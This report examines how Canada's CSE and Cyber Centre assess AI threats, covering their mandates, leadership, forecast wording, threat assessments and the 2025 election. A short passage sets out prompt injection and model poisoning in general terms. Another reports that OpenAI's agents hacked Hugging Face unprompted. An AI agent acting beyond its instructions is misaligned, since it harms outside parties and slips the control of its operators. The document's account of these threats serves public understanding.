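# Canada's Communications Security Establishment and Cyber Centre on AI threats

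## Who leads the two bodies and how they judge threats

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's foreign signals intelligence agency, which gathers intelligence from the communications and other electronic signals of people and organisations abroad. It also defends government networks and runs cyber operations against foreign targets. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) is the part of CSE that deals with the public. It publishes threat assessments, issues alerts and tells organisations how to protect themselves. Its main forecast is the National Cyber Threat Assessment (NCTA), and AI has taken up a growing share of its warnings.

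In *The Communications Security Establishment turns 80*, the intelligence historian Wesley Wark traces the agency back to 62 employees who reported for work in Ottawa in September 1946. By the end of March 2026 it had 4,178 employees, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026*, published on 29 June 2026.

### What each body may do

The Communications Security Establishment Act, in force since 2019, gives CSE a five-part mandate. CSE collects foreign intelligence and protects important networks and the information on them. It may run defensive cyber operations, which disrupt a foreign attacker during a major incident when other measures are not enough, and active cyber operations, which disrupt a foreign threat before it does harm. It also gives technical help to federal police, the military and the domestic intelligence service.

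The Cyber Centre handles defence and advice, while the rest of CSE handles spying and attacking. The Cyber Centre places sensors on federal, territorial and some provincial systems, and it responded to 3,216 incidents in 2025–2026, a little under half of them in federal institutions. In 2025, for example, it spotted a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access) against federal institutions. The intelligence teams worked out which tools the attackers had, and CSE then disrupted the attackers' infrastructure with a defensive cyber operation. Caroline Xavier, then chief of CSE, told the CDA Institute in a 2024 interview, *Is Canada Prepared for Incoming Cyber Threats?*, that people underestimate the value of having all these powers in one agency.

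CSE's cyber operations may not target Canadians anywhere or anyone in Canada, and active operations may not cause death or injury or interfere with justice or democracy. The Minister of National Defence must approve every operation. Active operations also need the consent of the Minister of Foreign Affairs, while defensive ones only require consulting that minister. An independent Intelligence Commissioner rules on the defence minister's authorisations for intelligence and cyber security work, and approved all nine reviewed in 2025–2026. The Commissioner did not review the four authorisations for foreign cyber operations.

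CSE and the Cyber Centre advise on AI threats. In March 2026, for instance, the Cyber Centre published a primer on ten security actions against AI-related threats. CSE's mandate gives it no power to regulate AI, so it cannot license a model, set binding rules for developers or take a product off the market. Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *'We are not doomed'* (2026).

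### Xavier, Jones, Khoury and Gupta

Xavier was chief from 2022 until October 2026, and the agency's AI strategy and latest annual report both open with messages from her. She came from elsewhere in the public service, where she had spent three years as assistant secretary to the Cabinet for security and intelligence. She had also worked at CSE earlier, running its IT infrastructure for a couple of years.

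In early September 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada announced that Scott Jones would become chief of CSE when Xavier retired. Jones joined CSE as a senior adviser on 9 September and became chief on 22 October. He had spent the first 22 years of his public service career at CSE and was the first head of the Cyber Centre, a post he held from 2018 to 2021 according to *Carney chooses senior bureaucrat Scott Jones to head cyberspy agency* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Between his two periods at CSE he ran Shared Services Canada, which *Bosses must treat digital breaches as more than tech issues* (Reevely, 2026) describes as essentially the federal government's IT department.

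Bill Robinson, who has followed Canadian signals intelligence for two decades, discusses Scott Jones's appointment as CSE chief in Lux Ex Umbra's *Scott Jones to be next CSE Chief* (2026). CSE's first four chiefs had spent their whole careers inside the agency, and the next four had never worked there. Robinson thinks a mix of inside and outside experience is better, because outsiders can need months or years to learn the job, while a pure insider may not know how the rest of Ottawa works. By that standard, Jones is a good fit. He is also the only chief to have run the Cyber Centre, so he has been responsible for public warnings as well as secret work. In his first weeks as chief, he was saying that AI helps defenders as well as attackers.

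Sami Khoury succeeded Jones as head of the Cyber Centre in August 2021. He had joined CSE as a research engineer in 1992 (The Record, *Sami Khoury, head of Canada's cyber agency, starts new role in government*). He left in 2024 to become the Government of Canada Senior Official for Cyber Security. In that post he advised deputy ministers and other senior officials (CSE, *Sami Khoury*). He has since retired from government (World Economic Forum, *Sami Khoury*).

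Rajiv Gupta, Khoury's deputy for three years, heads the Cyber Centre. Its *Executive team* page still listed him in that post on 1 December 2026, after the change of chief. Gupta is an engineer who worked on telecommunications software before he joined CSE in 2007. He later oversaw sensors, analytics and what the Cyber Centre calls "autonomous defence technologies" on federal networks.

### From secret sources to a public judgement

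The Cyber Centre can show only part of the evidence for the conclusions it publishes. Some of that evidence is foreign intelligence from the rest of CSE, which can reveal what attackers want and how they work. Some comes from its own view of Canadian networks. In 2025–2026 it identified 2,282 incidents itself and learned of another 934 from reports. Partners and open sources supply more evidence. In October 2025, for example, a network of incident response teams in the Americas passed on a hacking group's claim to have got into a water treatment plant in Quebec.

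Analysts judge how good the information is, look for other explanations, and write an unclassified version that protects sources and methods. CSE published seven of these assessments and bulletins in 2025–2026. Outside readers get the conclusion and some of the reasoning, but seldom the intelligence behind it. The exact wording matters because it is what they can later compare with events.

To keep the wording consistent, the Cyber Centre uses estimative language, a set of fixed expressions that each stand for a range of probability:

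| Expression | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–9% |
| Very unlikely, very improbable | 10–24% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 25–39% |
| Roughly even chance | 40–59% |
| Likely, probably | 60–74% |
| Very likely, very probable | 75–89% |
| Almost certainly | 90–99% |

The percentages express the analysts' judgement. They do not come out of a statistical model.

In a hypothetical example, the Cyber Centre judges it "very likely" that criminals will use AI-written malware (malicious software) against a Canadian hospital by the end of 2028. That means a 75 to 89% chance of such an attack and an 11 to 25% chance of none. If no attack happens by then, the judgment was not necessarily wrong.

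A batch of judgements is a much better test. Of twenty separate "very likely" forecasts, about 15 to 18 should come true. If only ten did, the analysts were almost surely overconfident: even at the bottom of the range, a result that poor has less than a 2% chance. If all twenty came true, they were probably too cautious, since that has less than a 10% chance even at the top of the range. (This arithmetic treats the forecasts as independent. Forecasts about AI often aren't, because one surprise in the technology can upset several of them at once.)

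None of this works for a sentence without a probability, a date or an event that somebody could check. The scale does not include "may", "could" or an unqualified "will", and Xavier usually uses an unqualified "will" when she talks about AI. Her statements are better read as positions than as numerical forecasts.

### Three different dangers

Warnings about "AI threats" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

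**Attackers using AI.** These threats come from people or states that choose to use AI to pursue a harmful aim more cheaply, quickly or easily, even if the tool itself is autonomous. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists many examples, including automated phishing, disinformation with deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video of real people) and autonomous malware aimed at critical infrastructure. In November 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* about AI-enabled tools that find and attack systems exposed to the internet.

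Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model treats them as commands. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until a trigger makes it give wrong output. An attacker may also be able to recover sensitive training data from a model. An organisation can face all of these attacks even if its adversaries have no AI of their own.

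An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human direction. According to The Canadian Press, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face although no human had told them to. No outside attacker had misused the agents or broken into them.

The defences differ too. Faster patching helps against a criminal with an AI tool. A system's owner has to defend against prompt injection by restricting what the model can read and do. When an agent goes beyond its instructions, its developer or operator has to contain it. Foreign intelligence probably helps least in that case, because there may be no hostile group whose plans CSE could intercept. One incident can also involve more than one category, as when an attacker uses prompt injection to take over somebody else's agent.

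CSE's strategy makes a similar distinction between AI security, which concerns compromised systems, and AI safety, which concerns systems that do not operate as their developers intended. Agents that act without instructions fall under safety. But CSE's examples of dangers "outside of adversarial hands" are mostly user error, misinformation and output that nobody can explain, and they do not include an agent breaking into another company's systems. The glossary makes this distinction less clear by including misuse under AI safety.

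### Xavier's position and CSE's own use of AI

Xavier thought CSE had to adopt AI quickly and under rules. In her opening message to the strategy, she called AI a "double-edged sword" and wrote that the agency could not risk waiting. She expected AI to amplify existing threats such as malware, ransomware and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access). She had made the same argument to the CDA Institute in 2024, when she said AI would make disinformation worse and bring more deepfakes and voice fraud.

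The strategy commits CSE to using AI in its own national security work, championing responsible and secure AI across the federal government, and understanding and countering malicious use of AI. The commitment to use AI extends to offence, since one of its goals is to explore how AI could support foreign cyber operations. CSE does not describe what that would involve.

Parts of the strategy are out of date. CSE wrote there that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "are not designed to be capable of reasoning" and have no concept of numeracy, which does not describe the models of 2026. By the time of the annual report, CSE was tracking "increasingly capable frontier models", the most advanced general systems, and warning that AI can shorten the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it.

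CSE has used machine learning for years. Its data scientists built a classifier that looks for previously unseen malware on government networks and quarantines what it finds. People cannot check every file by hand, so CSE also watches whether commercial antivirus software later flags the same files. If it does, CSE counts the prediction as correct and tunes the model accordingly. This is a sensible way to get labels without much manual work, but a file that the antivirus software never flags could be either a false alarm or the kind of custom malware the classifier is meant to catch.

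Translation is the other main use. Models produce rough translations so that analysts can search foreign-language material, and CSE's linguists vet them before they are used in decisions or reports. A newer tool, still in development as of the 2025–2026 report, uses large language models to translate from more than 200 languages, lets analysts query large datasets in plain language, and sorts material by theme. CSE's researchers have also built datasets to test how models behave before CSE uses them in operations.

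The main safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves what the system produces. CSE's ethics principles require a subject matter expert to validate any AI output that supports a decision. Elsewhere the strategy is looser, requiring the expert to remain responsible for such output "wherever appropriate". The malware classifier quarantines a file first and leaves the analysis for later, which is reasonable because malware can spread while an analyst is still reading. Quarantining a file also may not count as "supporting a decision". The rule is much clearer for an intelligence report than for automated network defence, where the pressure to act at machine speed is greatest.

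### What outsiders have found

There is little independent evidence on how CSE uses AI. Wark compared the new analysis tool to a Swiss army knife and approved of the report's insistence on the human workforce, but he was commenting on CSE's own account of a tool still in development.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has the power to examine CSE's internal workings and checks whether its activities comply with the law. In January 2026, NSIRA was studying how Canada's security agencies define, use and oversee AI. CJME reported that NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, told ministers the study would highlight "potential gaps or risks". That same month, CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* listed CSE among the agencies already using AI, in its case for cyber defence. No findings from the study were public by early December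 2026, so CSE has had none to respond to. CSE says that it welcomes independent review in general, and that in 2025–2026 it contributed to 26 external reviews, answered 454 questions and met every agreed deadline.

An earlier NSIRA review, *Communications Security Establishment's Network-Based Solutions and Related CS/IA Activities*, was not about AI but suggests where problems could lie. It examined CSE's network defence work, the area where CSE's AI acts with the least human involvement. The review found that CSE's reports to the Minister of National Defence, who authorises this work, lacked clarity and detail, which could leave the minister unable to make fully informed decisions. It also found that in limited cases the information CSE collected from external sources may have involved Canadians' privacy rights, and it made seven recommendations.

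## The AI judgements in the National Cyber Threat Assessment

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2018) released the first National Cyber Threat Assessment on 6 December 2018 and has published a new edition about every two years since. The latest, *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, came out on 30 October 2024 (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2024). Its analysts used information available by 20 September 2024 and made forecasts up to 2026. On the usual schedule, the next edition was due in autumn 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. The 2024 edition is still the Cyber Centre's main public forecast on AI, though shorter notices from 2026 have superseded parts of it.

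The assessment's central judgement is that AI is almost certainly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious cyber activity and improving the quality, scale and precision of that activity. "Almost certainly" is the highest rating on the Cyber Centre's scale of likelihood. Lower barriers mean that people with less skill or money can attempt attacks that used to need an expert. Attackers who were already capable can make their attacks more convincing, launch more of them and aim them better.

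These judgements describe what the analysts believed was already happening in September 2024. The analysts also made one forecast, that over the next two years technically skilled attackers would almost certainly try to misuse AI in new ways, including by automating parts of an attack.

AI has a modest place in the assessment. It is the first of five trends near the end, and none of the six key judgements at the front mentions it. The most prominent evidence is a chart of publicly reported generative AI incidents around the world that caused harm or nearly did. It shows 36 incidents in 2022, 107 in 2023 and a projected 138 in 2024. The chart is weak support for a judgement about cyber attacks because it includes other kinds of incidents, its counts rise with press attention, and the 2024 figure is projected from six months of data. The AI section also has twelve endnotes, and the analysts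 drew on classified reporting that they could not show.

### Phishing, code, data and influence

The Cyber Centre's most confident judgement was that criminals and states were almost certainly using large language models to improve social engineering. A model can write personalised emails in bulk, in correct and natural prose, without the clumsy phrasing that used to help recipients spot a scam. A deepfake can add a familiar voice or face, which makes a request for money or a password seem legitimate. In a separate chapter on cybercrime, the Cyber Centre expected fraud to keep growing for two years, partly because of chatbots and the ready-made phishing kits that criminals could buy.

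The Canadian fraud figures in that chapter don't isolate the effect of AI. Losses rose from $383 million in 2021 to $530 million in 2022, then to $567 million in 2023. Most of the increase came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and growth slowed in 2023, the first full year after the release. AI may still have made individual scams more effective.

The National Cyber Threat Assessment gives far less space to malicious code. The topic has no heading, and the only relevant line is the forecast about automating parts of the "cyber attack chain", the steps from finding a target to stealing or damaging its data. The assessment does not specify which steps.

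The Cyber Centre was one step less confident in its judgement on data analysis. States collect more data than their staff could read. The Cyber Centre judged that foreign intelligence services "very likely" use AI to find patterns in bulk data, learn about people and assets of interest, and plan further cyber operations. If that is right, a theft of seemingly unimportant records can become more damaging years later, once software can link them to other records. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check this judgement, because the analysis happens inside a foreign agency and the victim may not notice even the theft.

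The National Cyber Threat Assessment said that a growing number of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Israel, had "reportedly" used AI-generated articles, images and videos in their online influence campaigns. "Reportedly" attributes the claim to others and is not on the probability scale, so readers can't tell how likely the Cyber Centre thought it was. The analysts did use "very likely" for the narrower claim that these countries use AI to invent social media accounts and personas that make a message look popular. They also described fake news sites that imitate defunct local outlets and rely on AI-generated text.

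The National Cyber Threat Assessment is more cautious about whether AI-enhanced disinformation works. Even a convincing fake may not spread by itself. According to the assessment, AI-enhanced disinformation is more likely to catch on if it feeds an existing division, fills a gap in what people know, comes from a trusted source or arrives when there is little time to debunk it.

Some of the technical work behind such judgements has since become public through Canada's foreign interference inquiry. In a formerly top-secret assessment of machine learning in disinformation, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security evaluated several publicly available detectors of machine-generated media, using Twitter as the test case. The public edition would have benefited from similar testing, as it has no information on how well detectors perform.

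The edition also doesn't describe what AI could not do. The analysts didn't say whether a model could write working malware in 2024, find an unknown software flaw or run an attack unaided. Readers can infer some limits from the wording, since attackers would only "attempt" new uses and automate only "parts" of an attack. But a hospital's security manager could not have used the edition to decide whether to prepare for more convincing phishing emails or for much faster break-ins, which require different spending.

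### How AI went from target to tool

The 2020 edition listed AI, cloud computing and internet-connected devices as technologies of growing importance, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Centre for Cybersecurity provides new analysis and forecasts on threats*. That edition also covered deepfakes and states' use of data science to profile and track people.

The *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2023-2024* treats machine learning mostly as a target for attack. It covers the subject in a chapter on disruptive technologies, with cryptocurrency and quantum computing. Its main example is an image classifier that identifies a porcupine fish as a grizzly bear after someone alters the picture so slightly that people hardly notice. The same technique can work on security software, since small changes to malware may lead a detection model to pass it as harmless. The assessment also warns that an attacker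 who sends a model carefully chosen queries may be able to infer private information from its training data, such as somebody's health history.

The assessment covered deepfakes and text generators separately, under disinformation. Its main example was a March 2022 video in which a fake President Zelenskyy told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Here the assessment did acknowledge limits, saying that software could still flag commonly available kinds of deepfake and that people could easily spot some of them. It also forecast that threat actors would very likely use more deepfakes in influence campaigns as the tools improved. The Cyber Centre reported two years later that this had happened.

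The 2023–2024 edition does not discuss criminals using chatbots to write phishing emails. Its information cut-off was 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out.

The following summer, Sami Khoury, then head of the Cyber Centre, told Reuters that his agency had seen AI used in phishing emails, malicious code and disinformation (Satter, 2023, *AI being used for hacking and misinfo, top Canadian cyber official says*). Khoury gave no details or evidence, but he said AI-written malicious code was still at an early stage because a good exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is hard to write. He was more worried that models were changing too quickly for anyone to understand their malicious uses before release.

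Khoury's few sentences were in some ways more informative than the 2024 edition, which followed fifteen months later. He stated plainly two things that the edition did not: that the Cyber Centre had seen AI in malicious code, and how far the technology still had to go.

The National Cyber Threat Assessment also dropped most of the earlier material on attacking AI systems, keeping only a remark that AI companies and laboratories were very likely more prominent targets than before. Concentrating on attackers who use AI made sense given how quickly chatbots had spread. But Canadian organisations were connecting the same models to their own data, and the main public threat assessment no longer explained how an attacker could turn those models against them.

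### The judgement applied to ransomware

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files, or threaten to leak them, until the victim pays. The Cyber Centre extended its AI judgement to ransomware in the *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025-2027*, released on 28 January 2026 and based on information available by 4 September 2025. The Cyber Centre assessed that "some cybercriminals will almost certainly adopt AI capabilities" to target victims and lower the technical barriers to entry. This is oddly cautious, because it had judged in 2024 that AI was already lowering the barriers to cybercrime in general.

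The list that follows is more concrete. Criminals had been using generative AI for social engineering and deepfakes, as in 2024, and also to develop malware, research vulnerabilities and automate negotiations with victims. A gang with hundreds of victims presumably needs people who can negotiate in good English for days, and a chatbot can take over much of that work.

The evidence is thin, though. A single endnote supports the whole passage, and none of the Canadian cases described later in the outlook mentions AI. In the key judgements, ransomware groups are only "very likely" to continue exploiting advances in areas like AI. This may not be a contradiction, because the same sentence also covers cryptocurrency and new extortion tactics, and all of these together are less probable than any one alone.

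In its press release, *Cyber Centre releases Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2026), the Cyber Centre dropped the hedging and stated that the rise of AI had made ransomware attacks cheaper, faster and harder to detect. The outlook supports "cheaper", since its analysts wrote that AI eases criminals' shortages of skill and resources, but its AI section contains nothing about detection.

### Advice to organisations

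The Cyber Centre publishes advice with its assessments. In the guidance for the 2023–2024 edition, on its *National Cyber Threat Assessments* page, it told organisations to assess the risks of a new technology before adopting it. It advised those using machine learning to verify what they are doing with it and to practise operations security, which means keeping sensitive details from leaking through routine work. It also encouraged organisations to use AI to spot emerging trends. To counter disinformation, it recommended securing social media accounts and monitoring for false stories about the organisation.

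The advice on ransomware is older and simpler: update software, keep backups, be wary of phishing and turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Very little of this is specific to AI, which is defensible because a second factor can stop an intruder with a stolen password whether a person or a chatbot wrote the phishing email.

The advice to be wary of phishing has held up least well. The Cyber Centre judges that AI makes fraudulent emails harder to recognise, so a defence that depends on staff noticing them should get weaker as the models improve. Installing updates promptly matters more than it did in 2024, since attackers now need less time to exploit a known flaw.

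### How the judgements held up by 2026

Most of the AI judgements from 2024 are too vague to be proved wrong. For example, a few attempts anywhere in the world over two years would be enough to fulfil the forecast that skilled attackers would "attempt" novel misuse. The same edition has a better forecast, that ransomware would almost certainly keep growing for two years unless something seriously disrupted the criminals. This forecast is easier to check because it has a direction and a deadline, and the Cyber Centre later counted more Canadian ransomware incidents in 2024 than in 2023.

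Still, the 2024 National Cyber Threat Assessment was right to single out automation. On 30 November 2026 the federal government disclosed unauthorised activity on its networks that appeared to come from attackers with AI-enabled tools. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) says such tools can link, automate and repeat several stages of an attack across many targets. The 2024 assessment's description, "automating parts of the cyber attack chain to improve productivity", was correct but now understates the danger. That edition also does not mention agentic AI, the subject of the Cyber Centre's October *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026).

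The passage on speed is also out of date. In 2024 the analysts wrote that attacks were starting within days of a flaw's disclosure, but did not connect this with AI. In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned that the most capable models help attackers find and exploit flaws much faster, in some cases cutting the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. A company that planned its patching around the 2024 text could now patch too late.

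The claim that AI lowers barriers to entry is the hardest to settle. The Cyber Centre repeated it in June 2026, citing the 2024 edition and the ransomware outlook, but repeating the claim doesn't confirm it. The 2024 edition also states that criminal services for hire had almost certainly lowered the barriers, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. If a novice rents ransomware from one gang, buys a stolen password from another and has a chatbot write the threatening email, the outcome doesn't show how much the chatbot mattered.

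Ransomware counts don't show whether attacks now require much less skill. Incidents known to the Cyber Centre grew by an average of 26% a year from 2021 to 2024, and it expected the same average to continue through 2025. A sharp fall in the skill required should eventually produce faster growth. But many victims never report an attack, and better defences could be hiding an increase in attempts.

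Australian figures provide a partial check from outside Canada. Australia's cyber security agency responded to 1,524 incidents in 2025–26, up 21.6% from the year before, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). Defence Minister Richard Marles called AI "the defining force" of the year and said it let attackers find vulnerabilities faster and exploit them on a new scale. Yet cybercrime reports from the public stayed about level, at 82,000. Together, these figures fit existing attackers becoming faster and more productive somewhat better than many new ones arriving, though neither figure counts attackers directly.

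Better evidence would have to be about the attackers or their methods. Police could record how many of the people they charge had no technical background. The Cyber Centre, which already monitors federal networks for phishing, could estimate each year what share of phishing messages AI wrote and how many got past the filters. With a few years of such figures, the next edition could include an AI forecast that readers could check against later data.

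## The reports on AI and Canadian elections

CSE publishes a separate series on elections, *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, to tell Canadians how hostile states, criminals and activists could interfere with a vote. Editions came out in 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. CSE first raised the malicious use of AI in 2019, when making a deepfake still took money and technical knowledge. The 2025 edition is entirely about malicious uses of AI.

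### Attacks on voting and attacks on opinion

The Communications Security Establishment's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2023) separates attacks on election infrastructure from influence campaigns. An attacker can target infrastructure when people register, when they vote or when officials count the ballots. Influence campaigns target people, and their organisers might flood voters with fake stories, leak a party's stolen emails or take over a candidate's social media account.

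Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, is mostly useful for influence campaigns. Canadians vote on paper in federal elections and officials count the ballots by hand, so there are no voting machines to hack. Voter registration, election websites and officials' email are still exposed, and a phishing email written by a chatbot could give attackers access to any of them.

Attempts to influence people were already more common than attacks on election infrastructure before AI tools became cheap. For 2022, CSE counted 14 incidents worldwide that relied on manipulating people and two against election infrastructure. For 2015, it counted one that relied on manipulating people and three against infrastructure.

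### The count of 102 cases

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) released the next edition of *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* in March 2025, shortly before a federal election. Its analysts drew on classified and public reporting up to 27 January. They looked for AI-enabled activity around 151 elections held in 2023 and 2024, counting 124 national elections plus the 2024 European Parliament election once for each of the 27 member states.

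They found 102 reported cases of generative AI in 41 of the elections, or 27%. Sixty were disinformation campaigns with AI-made content, and 36 were known or likely "social botnets", networks of automated accounts that post and reply like people. The other six involved harassment of politicians with sexual deepfakes. (The summary gives 34 botnets, but only 36 fits the total.)

The previous edition had counted a single case between 2021 and 2023. The rise to 102 is too large to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates the growth. CSE also wrote in the 2023 edition that thousands of deepfakes of politicians were circulating on social media, so the count of one must have depended heavily on what qualified as a case. More people were also looking for AI use by 2024.

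The figures show that people used AI to interfere in elections in many countries, but not how many voters saw the material or whether it changed any votes. One crude fake is enough to put an election among the 41, alongside elections that faced months of coordinated activity. CSE thinks the count is almost certainly too low, because much activity goes unreported and AI-written text is hard to recognise.

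The analysts could not credibly attribute 49% of the activity to anyone. They linked 19% to Russia, 17% to domestic actors, 11% to China and 2% to Iran. Domestic actors, some of them political parties, accounted for more cases than China did. Readers could easily miss this in coverage such as Global News' *China, Russia ‘very likely’ to use AI* (2025), which focused on foreign states, as CSE's own key findings do.

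### What attackers did with AI

Most of the cases involved disinformation. A Russian network called Doppelganger created imitations of the *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* websites and filled them with articles written by language models. Its 700 fake sites drew only about 800,000 views in roughly ten months, according to German intelligence figures that CSE cites. Another Russian network used AI to swamp fact-checkers with requests to verify stories.

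A deepfake made for one target could be more effective. In October 2024 a Russian group released a video in which a former student appeared to accuse Tim Walz, the US vice-presidential candidate, of abuse. The group had probably researched students at the school where Walz had taught and copied the likeness of a real one. But the story attracted little attention until influential Americans repeated it. CSE judged it likely that most foreign AI content gets little visibility, and that when such content does spread, it is usually because people inside the target country share it.

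Sexual deepfakes can drive a politician out of public life without persuading any voters. The targets were mostly women and LGBTQ people. CSE attributed most of this material to criminals and other non-state actors, and judged it likely that someone had used it at least once to sabotage a candidate's campaign.

The evidence on phishing is much weaker. CSE knew of three phishing campaigns against political and government organisations in the two years and could not tell whether any of them used AI. It still judged that AI-enabled phishing against democratic targets would almost certainly increase. The main evidence for this judgment came from other settings, including an experiment in which an Oxford researcher used chatbots to draft personalised phishing emails to more than 600 British MPs but did not send them.

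States can also use AI to sort stolen data. Hackers linked to China obtained British voter registers with the names and addresses of people registered between 2014 and 2021. An analyst could combine such data with shopping, health or social media records to help decide whom to target and with what message. CSE judged that China likely has the ability and intent to build profiles of voters, politicians and journalists this way.

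### The forecasts for Canada

In 2023 CSE had forecast that AI-made content about national elections would almost certainly increase over two years. By its later count, disinformation campaigns with such content rose from seven in 2023 to 53 in 2024, although 2024 was also a much busier election year. CSE had also thought it likely that foreign adversaries would use generative AI against Canada's next federal election. In the 2025 edition it was more confident and named the countries:

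| Judgement about Canada | Expression | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, Russia and Iran will use AI-enabled tools to try to interfere before and during the 2025 election | Very likely | 75–89% |
| China will use its AI and data capabilities to push favourable narratives and disinformation among Canadian voters | Likely | 60–74% |
| People affiliated with China will target Chinese-Canadian communities on social media | Very likely | 75–89% |
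| Canada is a lower priority for Russia and Iran than the US or UK | Almost certain | 90–99% |
| Criminals will exploit the election for scams and fraud | Likely | 60–74% |
| Somebody will carry out a destructive cyber attack on election infrastructure, outside armed conflict | Very unlikely | 10–24% |
| Disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity will fundamentally undermine the integrity of Canada's democratic processes | Very unlikely | 10–24% |

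The first row could mean that all three countries would try, or that at least one would. Predicting that all three would try is much bolder, given how little priority CSE thought Russia and Iran gave Canada.

CSE meant the last row to reassure readers, and the press took it that way, but a chance of at least one in ten that a national election would be fundamentally undermined would be a reason for alarm. In its summary, CSE put the chance at "roughly 10-30%", a wider range than its own scale allows. The analysts could have chosen the step below, "almost no chance", but did not. Perhaps they were that worried, or perhaps they picked "very unlikely" for its everyday meaning.

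### What happened in April 2025

Canadians voted on 28 April 2025. The federal Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections Task Force (SITE) watched for interference from 24 March to 5 May. It reported to a panel of five senior public servants, who could warn the public if something threatened a free and fair election. CP24 (2025) reported the release of both groups' findings on 2 October. CSE belongs to SITE, so SITE's findings are not an independent test of CSE's forecasts.

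According to the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025), SITE observed no significant use of generative AI by hostile states, whose methods were broadly the same as in earlier elections. In the largest operation, a popular news account on the Chinese platform WeChat published articles about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and 30 smaller accounts boosted them. The boosted articles had an estimated one to three million views, but SITE could not tell how many were in Canada. Other accounts spread material about an arrest warrant and bounty that Hong Kong police had issued for Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. SITE did not describe either operation as using AI. A Russian network of websites recycled state media stories about the election to very small audiences.

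The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group with some federal funding, was less worried about WeChat. In *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025), it reported that only four of the account's 93 posts in March concerned Canada, and that those four drew ordinary engagement. It saw little in the text to suggest an attempt to influence the vote. But the Observatory was judging the account's public posts, while SITE had intelligence linking the account to a Chinese Communist Party commission and had detected the smaller accounts behind it. The Observatory's findings are therefore good evidence that the operation was modest, but weaker evidence that no operation took place.

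Criminals made the most visible use of AI. Fake news stories, made to look like they came from the CBC and other outlets, used deepfakes of party leaders to sell fraudulent investments. The Observatory found 100 Facebook pages promoting them during the campaign. None appeared to be in Canada, and most were in the United States, Vietnam and Ukraine. There was some evidence of Russian involvement, but the main aim was to steal money. SITE treated such scams as fraud, not foreign interference.

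Researchers estimated that more than 100,000 Canadians saw the most popular ad. In the Observatory's survey, 24% of respondents recalled seeing a post or page that posed as a real news source, and another 24% weren't sure whether they had. Of those who recalled seeing one, 58% said they had recognised it as fake immediately. The 24% who recalled one and the 58% who recognised it exclude anyone who was fooled and never found out.

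Some of the political material came from Canadians. False claims tying Carney to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew more than 19 million views on X. People posted AI-generated pictures alongside real photographs of Carney and Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell at a 2013 music festival, so the 19 million figure does not measure how far the AI-generated pictures spread. Suspicious accounts produced less than 1% of the views, and popular right-wing influencers did far more to spread the story.

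AI-written articles also gave false figures for party leaders' wealth, including a claim that the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had $25 million in assets. Indian news outlets republished figures from such articles, and chatbots kept repeating the false claims after journalists had corrected them, none of which required a disinformation campaign.

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector for AI-generated images on 187,778 image posts they collected from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. It flagged 5.9% of the images overall, with rates of 7.9% on X and 2.2% on Bluesky. On X, the rate was higher for right-leaning accounts (9.7%) than for left-leaning ones (6.5%). The researchers used "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, and about half of those flagged were benign political content, such as satire, or had nothing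 to do with politics.

The detector had correctly classified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of fakes in a test on 1,220 manually checked examples. At those rates, the true share of AI images would be about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight flagged images would be real. The overall estimate is therefore fairly accurate, even though some individual labels are wrong.

Flagged images received 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The second figure is less certain, because another AI model judged what each image was for and the researchers reported no accuracy test for that step. Realistic fabricated images were an exception to the low reach and got more views than most other political fakes. The study did not cover TikTok or Facebook, where most of the scam ads ran. On TikTok, the Observatory and a partner laboratory examined nearly 700 accounts that often posted about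 the election, and found that about 30% either showed no face or published mainly AI-generated content.

CSE's forecast about criminals was the most accurate. Its forecast of Chinese activity aimed at Chinese-Canadian communities was also correct, though that activity apparently relied little on AI. The forecast that China, Russia and Iran would use AI-enabled tools remains unconfirmed. SITE did not rule out minor use and thought foreign actors had probably become better at hiding, and outsiders would not notice a foreign agency using AI to analyse voter data. SITE's published findings have no section on Iran. If an election with no significant AI use by hostile states can't count as evidence against the forecast, voters learned little from it.

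SITE also saw no significant cyber incidents related to the election. The panel concluded that nothing had affected Canada's ability to hold a free and fair vote, and the Observatory found that the election's integrity and outcome were not compromised. CSE had expected this result, but one election isn't enough to tell whether 10 to 24% was the right probability.

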